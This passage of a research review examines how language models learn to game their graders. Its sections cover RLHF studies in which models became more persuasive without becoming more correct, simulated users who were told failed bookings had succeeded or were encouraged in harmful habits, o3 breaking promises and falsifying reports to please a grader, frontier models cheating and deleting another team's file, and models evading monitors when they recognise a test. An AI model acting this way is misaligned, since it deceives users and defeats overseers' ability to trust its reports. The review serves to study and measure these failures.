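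A policy that predicted its judge's verdicts case by case would not behave like this, but one that merely believed "this judge distrusts answers about former states" might, so the pattern does not rule out a crude strategy. Neither study shows that the policy used one, however, because neither varied what the policy believed about its evaluator. One test would be to tell Yue and Vance's trained policy that a grader with the correct answers will score it from now on. If it began naming former-state capitals again, while policies with no reason to distrust their grader showed no comparable change, its refusals would depend at least partly on a belief about the grader.

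Larger models would make that test more informative, since they are more likely to have usable beliefs about how developers grade them. Both studies trained only a small set of weights added to models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and training all the weights might produce larger effects. Yue and Vance found a weaker avoidance effect in three smaller models, so the effect may grow with size, but these models came from different families. Yue and Vance also tried to test for the effect in open-ended requests but could not, because the judges' rejections of harmless answers did not cluster by category.

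Replicating Lee and colleagues' results matters more than scaling them up. Most of their conditions had two runs per policy, and checkpoints from a single run often differed more than the conditions did. More runs with an active gate could settle whether delegation itself shifts harm to cases where the judge is confident. Repeating the yes-or-no reward on Qwen, and adding rewards with three or five levels, would show how much of the judge's doubt a reward has to preserve to prevent escape. Human labels from the start and end of training, with better agreement between annotators, would show whether the amount of passed harm really falls.

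## Studies with human evaluators

People are too slow to score every output in a training run, so researchers who study human evaluators usually train a policy against a stand-in for human judgement and ask people to assess the results afterwards. The best-known study of this kind found that training made wrong answers more convincing, but a later re-analysis disputes the cause.

### Approval without correctness

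In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose two tasks with answer keys so that they could compare people's verdicts with the truth. In the reading task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

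The researchers trained both policies with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, a program received the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitates how people check programs, since evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

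Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers, with access to the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions in each task and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs approved |
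|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. Approval of wrong outputs rose by about 24 points in the reading task and 18 in programming. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance.

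The evaluators were no less careful with the trained policy's output. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the policy was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for between 71 and 90 per cent of the evaluators, depending on the case, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

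The evaluators' comments suggest that the reading policy's wrong arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence before training, but afterwards were consistent and backed by invented quotations or statistics that readers found persuasive. They also suggest that the programming policy's wrong programs became harder to read after training, so evaluators relied more on tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained policy's attempt at the same problem passed 58 per cent of the benchmark's tests, and its errors were easier to spot.

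Evaluators also became more confident in some of their mistakes. In the reading task, they more often approved wrong answers with 100 per cent confidence. In programming, the increase was mainly in wrong programs approved with 75 per cent confidence. Wen and colleagues warn that these figures are not true probabilities, because the payments discouraged evaluators from expressing doubt. A programmer earned $9 for a right verdict given with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one, and $2 for choosing "unsure". Someone guessing at random would have earned $5 on average by claiming certainty. But the payments were the same before and after training, so they do not explain the shift.

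The researchers also trained policies on true correctness and had people judge the outputs for a subset of the questions. This improved correctness, and people approved far fewer wrong outputs than after ordinary training. In the reading task, though, the policy had no incentive to explain itself well, and its unconvincing explanations led evaluators to choose "unsure". Evaluators therefore had more doubts about this policy than about the ordinarily trained one, which had become more persuasive but not more correct. A confidence gate based on these verdicts would have sent the better policy's answers for review and let many of the other policy's mistakes through.

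### A dispute over the training set-up

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) argues that it was not. Using the original code and the general reward model, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the study's pattern in the reading task, where the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98 per cent of questions. Even the original starting model chose B 88.5 per cent of the time.

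The code turned out to cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to settle the question, it answered no for 88.6 per cent of the training examples and 86.4 per cent of the validation examples. The policy therefore usually could not know the answer. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but no part of the passage, so they could not check which answer was correct.

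Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages for both the policy and the reward model. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, because Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens at a time. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions to distinguish genuine quotations from invented ones. Accuracy and reward both rose during training, so the reward hacking had disappeared. Accuracy went from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original set-up it had gone from about 52 to about 50.

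They then put the shortened passages back and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is good evidence that the policy needed the full passages to improve. But the reward hacking did not return, so the newer model or the new instructions were enough to remove it. This undercuts the critique's statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the hacking. Chandna and colleagues also counted a case as hacking only if reward rose and accuracy fell. A policy that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed at chance would not qualify, although that is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

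The re-run also covered only one of the original three cases, the reading task with the general reward model. No people judged its outputs, so it did not test whether the rise in human errors would disappear. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming effect. The criticism therefore weakens the programming result less than the rest of the original evidence, but that result comes from ten evaluators and only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049).

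Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately used flawed reward models to imitate flawed supervision, and that they had neither instructed the policy to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They withheld the passage from the reward model because real evaluators have no time to check a long text, and because judges in earlier experiments had not seen the full text either. They added that developers who cannot afford to train on long inputs often shorten them.

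That defence has some merit, since developers do train on flawed rewards without meaning to. But the paper did not mention either limitation, so its readers could not have known how little the policy and the reward model were given. As the critics point out, the judges in the earlier experiments also had help that this reward model lacked, including a tool that verified quotations.

### When neither side can tell what is true

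The dispute is more useful than either paper alone, because it helps identify when training on approval produces persuasion. Suppose, as a simplification, that an argument's reward is

$$R=a\,C+b\,P$$

where *C* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, *P* is how persuasive the argument sounds, and *a* and *b* are how much each one affects the score. Without the passage, the reward model can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, so *a* is close to zero. Without the passage, the policy also has almost no way to raise *C*. Either problem leaves persuasiveness as the main route to a higher reward. The original training had both, and the re-run fixed them together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

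The human evaluators had the passage but only three minutes to use it, and most people take about 15 minutes to read a text of 5,000 tokens. For them, *a* was above zero but small, and the arguments the policy had learned to make to satisfy the reward model persuaded them too. The study did not vary the time limit, so it does not show how much more time people would have needed to resist these arguments.

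This also limits what the reading task can show about steering. The reward model lacked the relevant knowledge on every question, so the policy could not have moved toward or away from the reward model's uncertainty. It could only find the outputs that the uncertain reward model scored highest, and those happened to make people sure of wrong answers. A better test would give the evaluator the passage for half the questions and let the policy choose which ones to answer.

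### Arguments that nobody can check

One proposed way to help human evaluators is *debate*, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that the honest debater can lead the judge to one small false claim in the other's case, which the judge can check without understanding the rest. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe debates in which people played all the roles, mostly on physics questions. They fixed several problems, such as debaters who evaded questions or changed the meaning of their words, but had no fix for what they call *obfuscated arguments*.

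An obfuscated argument is a long case for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater can find them. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. The two cases look nearly identical to the judge, because every step checked in the correct argument holds up, and so does almost every step in the flawed one.

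The number RSA-2048 is a simple example. Mathematicians can quickly prove that it has factors, but nobody knows what they are. Someone who claims that it has none can split the claim into two parts, that there are no factors below some value and that there are none above it. At least one part must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which could find the factors. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge for long, because the two sides' arguments look so different. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Two honest arguments had each reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single step to side with the honest debater.

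In these debates, the judge's uncertainty helps the dishonest debater. It is enough that the judge cannot tell a false argument from a true one, even if the judge doesn't believe it. In the reading task, by contrast, the trained policy's arguments removed people's doubts. The debaters were also people who understood what their judge could check, so they led the judge into such arguments deliberately. Barnes and Christiano give worked examples but no success rate, and their experiments don't show whether reinforcement learning would find the same approach.

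### Putting a price on doubt

In *prover–estimator debate*, obfuscation earns little even if nobody finds the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two sides different jobs:

1. The *prover* answers the question and breaks the case for its answer into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* states how likely each claim is to be true.
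3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The prover breaks that claim down in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

The prover gains in proportion to the size of the estimator's error, provided that it correctly says whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose the prover splits a false case into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side can identify it. The estimator can give each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats this in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore no longer benefits from moving the debate into areas that nobody understands, because the estimator can report its uncertainty and lose little.

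The estimator can also use low probabilities to defeat a correct argument, if that argument depends on every step being right. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires *stability*. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being changed from true to false or the reverse, then the conclusion must satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{conclusion changes}]\le\rho\,\varepsilon$$

for a modest value of ρ. Take the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of them do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. If only 50 out of 99 do, a single mistake is enough and ρ is 50. For a proof in which each of *q* steps is essential, ρ equals *q*.

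The second assumption is that the prover can correctly answer every smaller question in its own argument. The theory also takes the human's answers to the final questions as the standard of truth, so it does not protect against the kind of error Wen's evaluators made. If the assumptions fail, the protocol is meant to fail safely. An honest estimator still wins on average against false arguments, but some correct arguments also lose.

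The guarantees are weak in practice. In a debate of depth *d*, an honest prover can count on an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1), while a final-round error can be worth up to 1. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the guaranteed payoff is 1/256. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten claims per round. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability did not work, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

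*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the earlier paper, presents a simpler protocol. The second debater can either win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, or pick one claim to examine further. If the argument is stable and its conclusion false, picking a claim at random with suitable probabilities finds a false one with a probability of at least 1/ρ. For ρ = 4 and a depth of 3, one debate exposes the lie with a probability of at least 1/64, and about 190 debates give a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. This guarantee holds for each question, while the earlier one held only on average.

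Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses people only to answer individual questions. Long arguments in which every step matters will therefore probably still take a lot of human effort to check, unless researchers can assume something about how human judgements are structured. Both papers are theoretical, and neither trains a debater.

Recent evidence on human judges is more encouraging, though it concerns much shorter arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent afterwards. When a single model argued for one answer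 and the judge could only question it, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after).

A lone persuader could still have misled some people even though the average did not change, because the single model defended the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others. The study shows that people can benefit from hearing both sides. But none of the debaters had trained against these judges, so it does not show whether the benefit would last once a policy had learned what convinces them. Judges who were very sure after a debate were right more often. In the reading task of Wen and colleagues, by contrast, training the model had made complete confidence a less reliable sign that a judgment was correct.

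### Training on what users like

Companies can also collect feedback from the people who use their products, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This feedback is cheap and plentiful, but users see only part of what a model does and may approve of advice that later harms them. To study the effects of training on such feedback, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on reactions from simulated users. They repeatedly collected conversations, used the simulated users' reactions to identify the best and worst, and retrained the model on those.

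In one environment, the model tries to book something for the user, and the booking tool returns an error that only the model can see. Users tended to react badly when the model reported the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of booking at all. The false claim, like the *deceptive inflation* in Lang and colleagues' theory, makes the result look better than it is. It also gives the user no reason for doubt, so the user confidently approves a failed booking.

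In conversations that resembled therapy, some simulated users gave good ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit, and others did not. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded this encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while treating everyone else appropriately. An average over all users would hardly reveal this, and a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13 per cent chance of including none of these users.

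In this simulation, a policy learned to recognize where its evaluator was unreliable. The descriptions of the susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. A learned rule that responds to these hints is enough to explain the result, even if the policy had no beliefs about how ratings work. When the researchers let the trained models reason in private, some of the reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but more often it rationalized whatever training had rewarded. Such reasoning is weak evidence of strategy, since it could have come after the choice instead of guiding it.

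Williams and colleagues say that their feedback is unrealistic for most users but plausible for some. Because the users were language models following instructions, the study shows what a policy can learn from such feedback but not how common the feedback is. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. Adding safety examples to training, or using a judge to filter out bad conversations, helped in some environments but led to subtler manipulation in others.

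On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The software developer Willison quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its further explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

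This is better evidence than a simulation that the problem occurs in practice, but weaker evidence about its cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and its early assessment was only that each change may have contributed. It published no comparison with a model trained without the clicks. Its account also doesn't show whether users were unsure about the answers they liked. A user can be certain they enjoyed a reply but still misjudge its effects over several weeks. OpenAI pointed to this problem in its first statement, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), when it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

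OpenAI's standard evaluations before release missed the model's sycophancy, though some expert testers felt that the model seemed slightly off. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company released the model anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. A model trained to win users' approval was likely to do well on a test that measured their approval, so the testers' unease was more independent evidence.

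## Observations of frontier models in training

The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained may have learned to manipulate without any belief about how ratings work, but a model needs such a belief to manipulate strategically. The strongest models are the most likely to have one, because their training text describes how developers grade language models and because they go through far more reinforcement learning than the small models in most experiments.

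*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026) reports a direct test on o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI collaborated on the study with Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI systems covertly pursue their own goals.

### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and the grader a model tries to please can be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor in deployment. In a shorter post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they explain that reward-seeking and reward hacking do not imply each other. For example, a model that marks every difficult software test as "skip" is hacking its reward, but it may only be following a narrow habit. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may do honest work as long as it expects that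 to score well.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that tries to do what its developers want behaves the same as one that tries to please its grader whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The reasoning that models write before answering gives some clues. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The o3 checkpoint (a copy saved during training) reasoned about the grader and returned 4.

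The researchers picked that example by hand, but they also measured how often graders came up. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. At least some of those actions occurred in transcripts that never mentioned a grader, so reading the reasoning isn't enough to detect them all.

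### Two copies with opposite beliefs

One way to test whether a model follows its grader's preference is to state that preference in the prompt, but capable models can recognize this as a test. When a prompt set a grader's preference against a user's, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and followed the user. This could mean that it serves users, or that it expected the real grader to reward doing so.

Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks, written as though some claim about the grader were true. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI system acting on that information, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

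A single belief still leaves an ambiguity. Suppose the documents say that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and the model starts writing them. It may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. The researchers saw inferences of this kind in early trials. They therefore gave an opposing party the opposite preference and trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions while users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies on the same tasks:

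$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here *R* is how often feature *f* appears in the output, *G* is the grader and *D* is the opposing party. The subscripts show which party prefers the feature and which prefers its opposite. If the first copy writes comprehensions 70 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. For most comparisons the researchers used the difference in log-odds, because a rate already close to 0 or 100 per cent has little room to change.

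The conflicting preferences came from users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law on coding style. Besides comprehensions, the documents covered single versus double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors. These choices are matters of taste, so a shift mostly reflects whose preference the model follows.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please one known party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users came out as slightly favouring the grader, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way. Redwood Research also supplied two models it had trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b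 and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so training them to cheat in one way seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general.

### The rise during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

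From the early to the late checkpoints, the average gap grew in all three pairs that included the grader. It changed little in the three pairs that did not, such as users versus OpenAI's leadership. This contrast suggests that later checkpoints weren't simply better at absorbing documents, which should have widened every gap. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a test about promises, but mixed on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. The researchers don't know why, but the models may have recalled the documents less often in those two settings.

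Because quotation marks are harmless, Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment using honesty instead. In the test about promises, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needs to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter how and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. The last column, calculated from these rates, is the first copy's odds of breaking its promise divided by the second copy's odds.

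| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. In both tests, the late checkpoint largely did what it believed the grader wanted, even when it had also learned that the developers wanted the opposite.

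The late checkpoint had broken its promise at about the same 87 per cent rate before any fine-tuning, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. The late model could therefore behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, probably because all of them made honesty more prominent.

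This is much better evidence of strategy than anything from the small models, because the task stayed the same, only the beliefs differed, and the fine-tuning didn't reward any behaviour. But it comes from one training run of one model family, on short tasks, and the checkpoints had not yet received the safety training that OpenAI gives a model before release. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also have changed more than the intended belief.

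A larger limit for the question of steering is that the study varied what the grader *prefers*, not where it is *unsure*. A model can follow a grader's preference for a style of quotation marks without knowing which outputs the grader misjudges. Højmark and colleagues did not test this, but the same design could. Two copies of a model could learn that the grader rewards correct work but has difficulty assessing one kind of work, with a different kind for each copy. If each copy's mistakes then became more common in the kind its own grader supposedly has difficulty assessing, that would be evidence of steering toward uncertainty. If they became more common where the grader is supposedly confident but wrong, that would be evidence of a strategy that a confidence gate could not catch.

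### How often models cheat

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*. A year later, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and, according to Højmark and colleagues, detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up.

How often models cheat depends heavily on the task. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering the agents they use internally. According to a machine-made summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents cheated in at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of at least eight hours. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on its tests of five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. According to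 Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

In *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security firm Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. The kind of cheating also changed, with fewer searches for published solutions and more attempts to find answers in the testing system.

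Earlier audits had suggested a much smaller problem. Kouremetis cites one by the US standards agency NIST that found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. The models, the prompts and how carefully each auditor looked may each explain part of the difference.

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models do much better on a test of cheating that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported it.

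The table's four figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The rest come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
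| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI had the highest detected rate in METR's June results and the lowest in Gray Swan's November results, though the tests were different. Its own results for GPT-6 Astra, released between the two, also suggest improvement. In realistic browsing and office tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorized transactions or getting around controls.

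### What a lower rate can mean

A test can count only the cheating that it detects. If a model cheats in a share *c* of runs and the test catches a share *d* of those, the published rate is

$$v=c\times d$$

Suppose an old model cheats in 10 per cent of runs and the test detects 80 per cent of those cases, so the published rate is 8 per cent. The next model's published rate is 2 per cent. It may cheat in only 2.5 per cent of runs, with detection unchanged, or it may still cheat in 10 per cent, with the test now detecting only 20 per cent of cases. The published rate doesn't show which explanation is right. The rate can also fall because a model recognizes tests and cheats less in them than in ordinary use. In that case, the cheating rate *c* and the detection rate *d* are both accurate for the test but misleading about the model's behavior elsewhere.

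Apollo Research asks in *Scheming research* whether models that visibly misbehave less are becoming aligned or just getting better at doing what they believe the grader rewards. Reward-seeking makes the second more plausible, since a test for cheating is also a grader. If late o3 checkpoints keep promises mainly when they believe graders reward honesty, a similar model could score very well on an honesty test without being honest elsewhere.

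A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that recognizing a test can make a model cheat much less. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a test environment in which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheats and added one line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent.

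This comparison resembles a test for strategy because only the information about oversight changed. But the line about oversight may also have reminded the model to behave, or triggered a learned rule about benchmarks. The comparison covers a single environment, chosen because the model cheats there, and peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

The same post illustrates the detection problem. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on peralice's wider benchmark, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, although Gray Swan gives both models the same rate. When peralice first skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, they looked like false alarms. On closer reading, peralice found that Fable 5.2 had misreported numbers in its solutions, enough to change what the solutions did. Peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims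 and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that it had improved greatly only on more recognizable opportunities to cheat.

Still, some of the improvement Gray Swan measured is probably real. An agent that deletes another team's file leaves a trace in the environment whatever it writes in its report, so better concealment is an unlikely explanation in such scenarios. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them by accident. The models may still have recognized the scenarios as tests, which researchers could check by comparing each model's behaviour with and without cues that it is being observed. They could also separately measure how often cheating is detected in runs where they already know it took place.

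### Four conditions for gaming oversight

The worry behind these studies is that a model could knowingly direct poor or harmful work to places where its overseers cannot judge it. For that to happen, the model must know that it has a grader, predict where the grader is weak, gain something by using the weakness, and go unnoticed. If *K*, *W*, *G* and *U* stand for these conditions, the chance that all of them hold is

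$$P=P(K)\,P(W\mid K)\,P(G\mid K,W)\,P(U\mid K,W,G)$$

As an illustration, if each of the four factors is 0.7, their product is 0.24, and if each rises to 0.9, the product is 0.66. Having many factors is therefore reassuring only while the individual factors are low, and a more capable model could raise several of them at once.

**Knowing the grader.** This link has the best evidence. Besides the belief experiments, *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？* (钟, 2026), an article on the o3 work, reports that explicit remarks about a scenario looking like an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over the same training run. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8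 and found signs of unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes.

There is little evidence on whether models can predict where a grader is unsure. The closest observation comes from Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5, as Højmark and colleagues summarize them. The model's internal activity distinguished training environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones, and the distinction grew during training. This activity represents where grading is weak, but not where the grader is unsure. Models' written reasoning also contains mistakes about whether a grader is present and what it rewards. The small models that learned from a judge's uncertainty did not predict its individual verdicts.

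Cheating helps a model score higher when the grader checks only the result. In Kouremetis's audit, it raised some models' pass rates as much as fivefold. There is also causal evidence from training environments that Fable 5's internal representation of the grader increased its reward. When Anthropic suppressed that representation, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. But the changes were mainly in habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, which is very different from directing harmful work to where the evaluator can't detect it. Any gain from the evaluator's uncertainty also depends on how developers treat doubtful cases.

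**Going unnoticed.** Every published case is one that somebody noticed, so the evidence for this link is biased toward failed concealment. Some attempts nearly succeeded. According to URIBurner's summary of METR's assessment, about 25 of 44 misalignment incidents involved deception, and 5 included actions that could have fooled users even on a closer look. Højmark and colleagues cite a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then altered its submission to avoid suspicion. Written reasoning may become less useful for catching such cases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports results that underline the need for ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

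No study has observed all four conditions together in a model that was steering by its grader's uncertainty. The second condition has the weakest support, and it is the one that nobody has tested by changing a frontier model's beliefs. If a condition failed, that would rule out only strategic steering. Selection can still move a policy toward confident misses without the first two conditions, as it seems to have done in several of the smaller experiments.

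### Two warnings and a risk assessment

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback and co-wrote the work on obfuscated arguments, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). Christiano's reason was that training rewards models for high scores instead of for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The reward-seeking results support the claim that models are learning to game the grading, but they don't by themselves support the three-year timeline or show how gaming a grader would lead to a takeover.

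A few months earlier, Anthropic had judged the risk from its own models to be low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would probably do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. That would weaken several of these arguments at once, because they rely partly on how the models behave in tests.

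In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited, not that safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

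The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the conclusions did not change.

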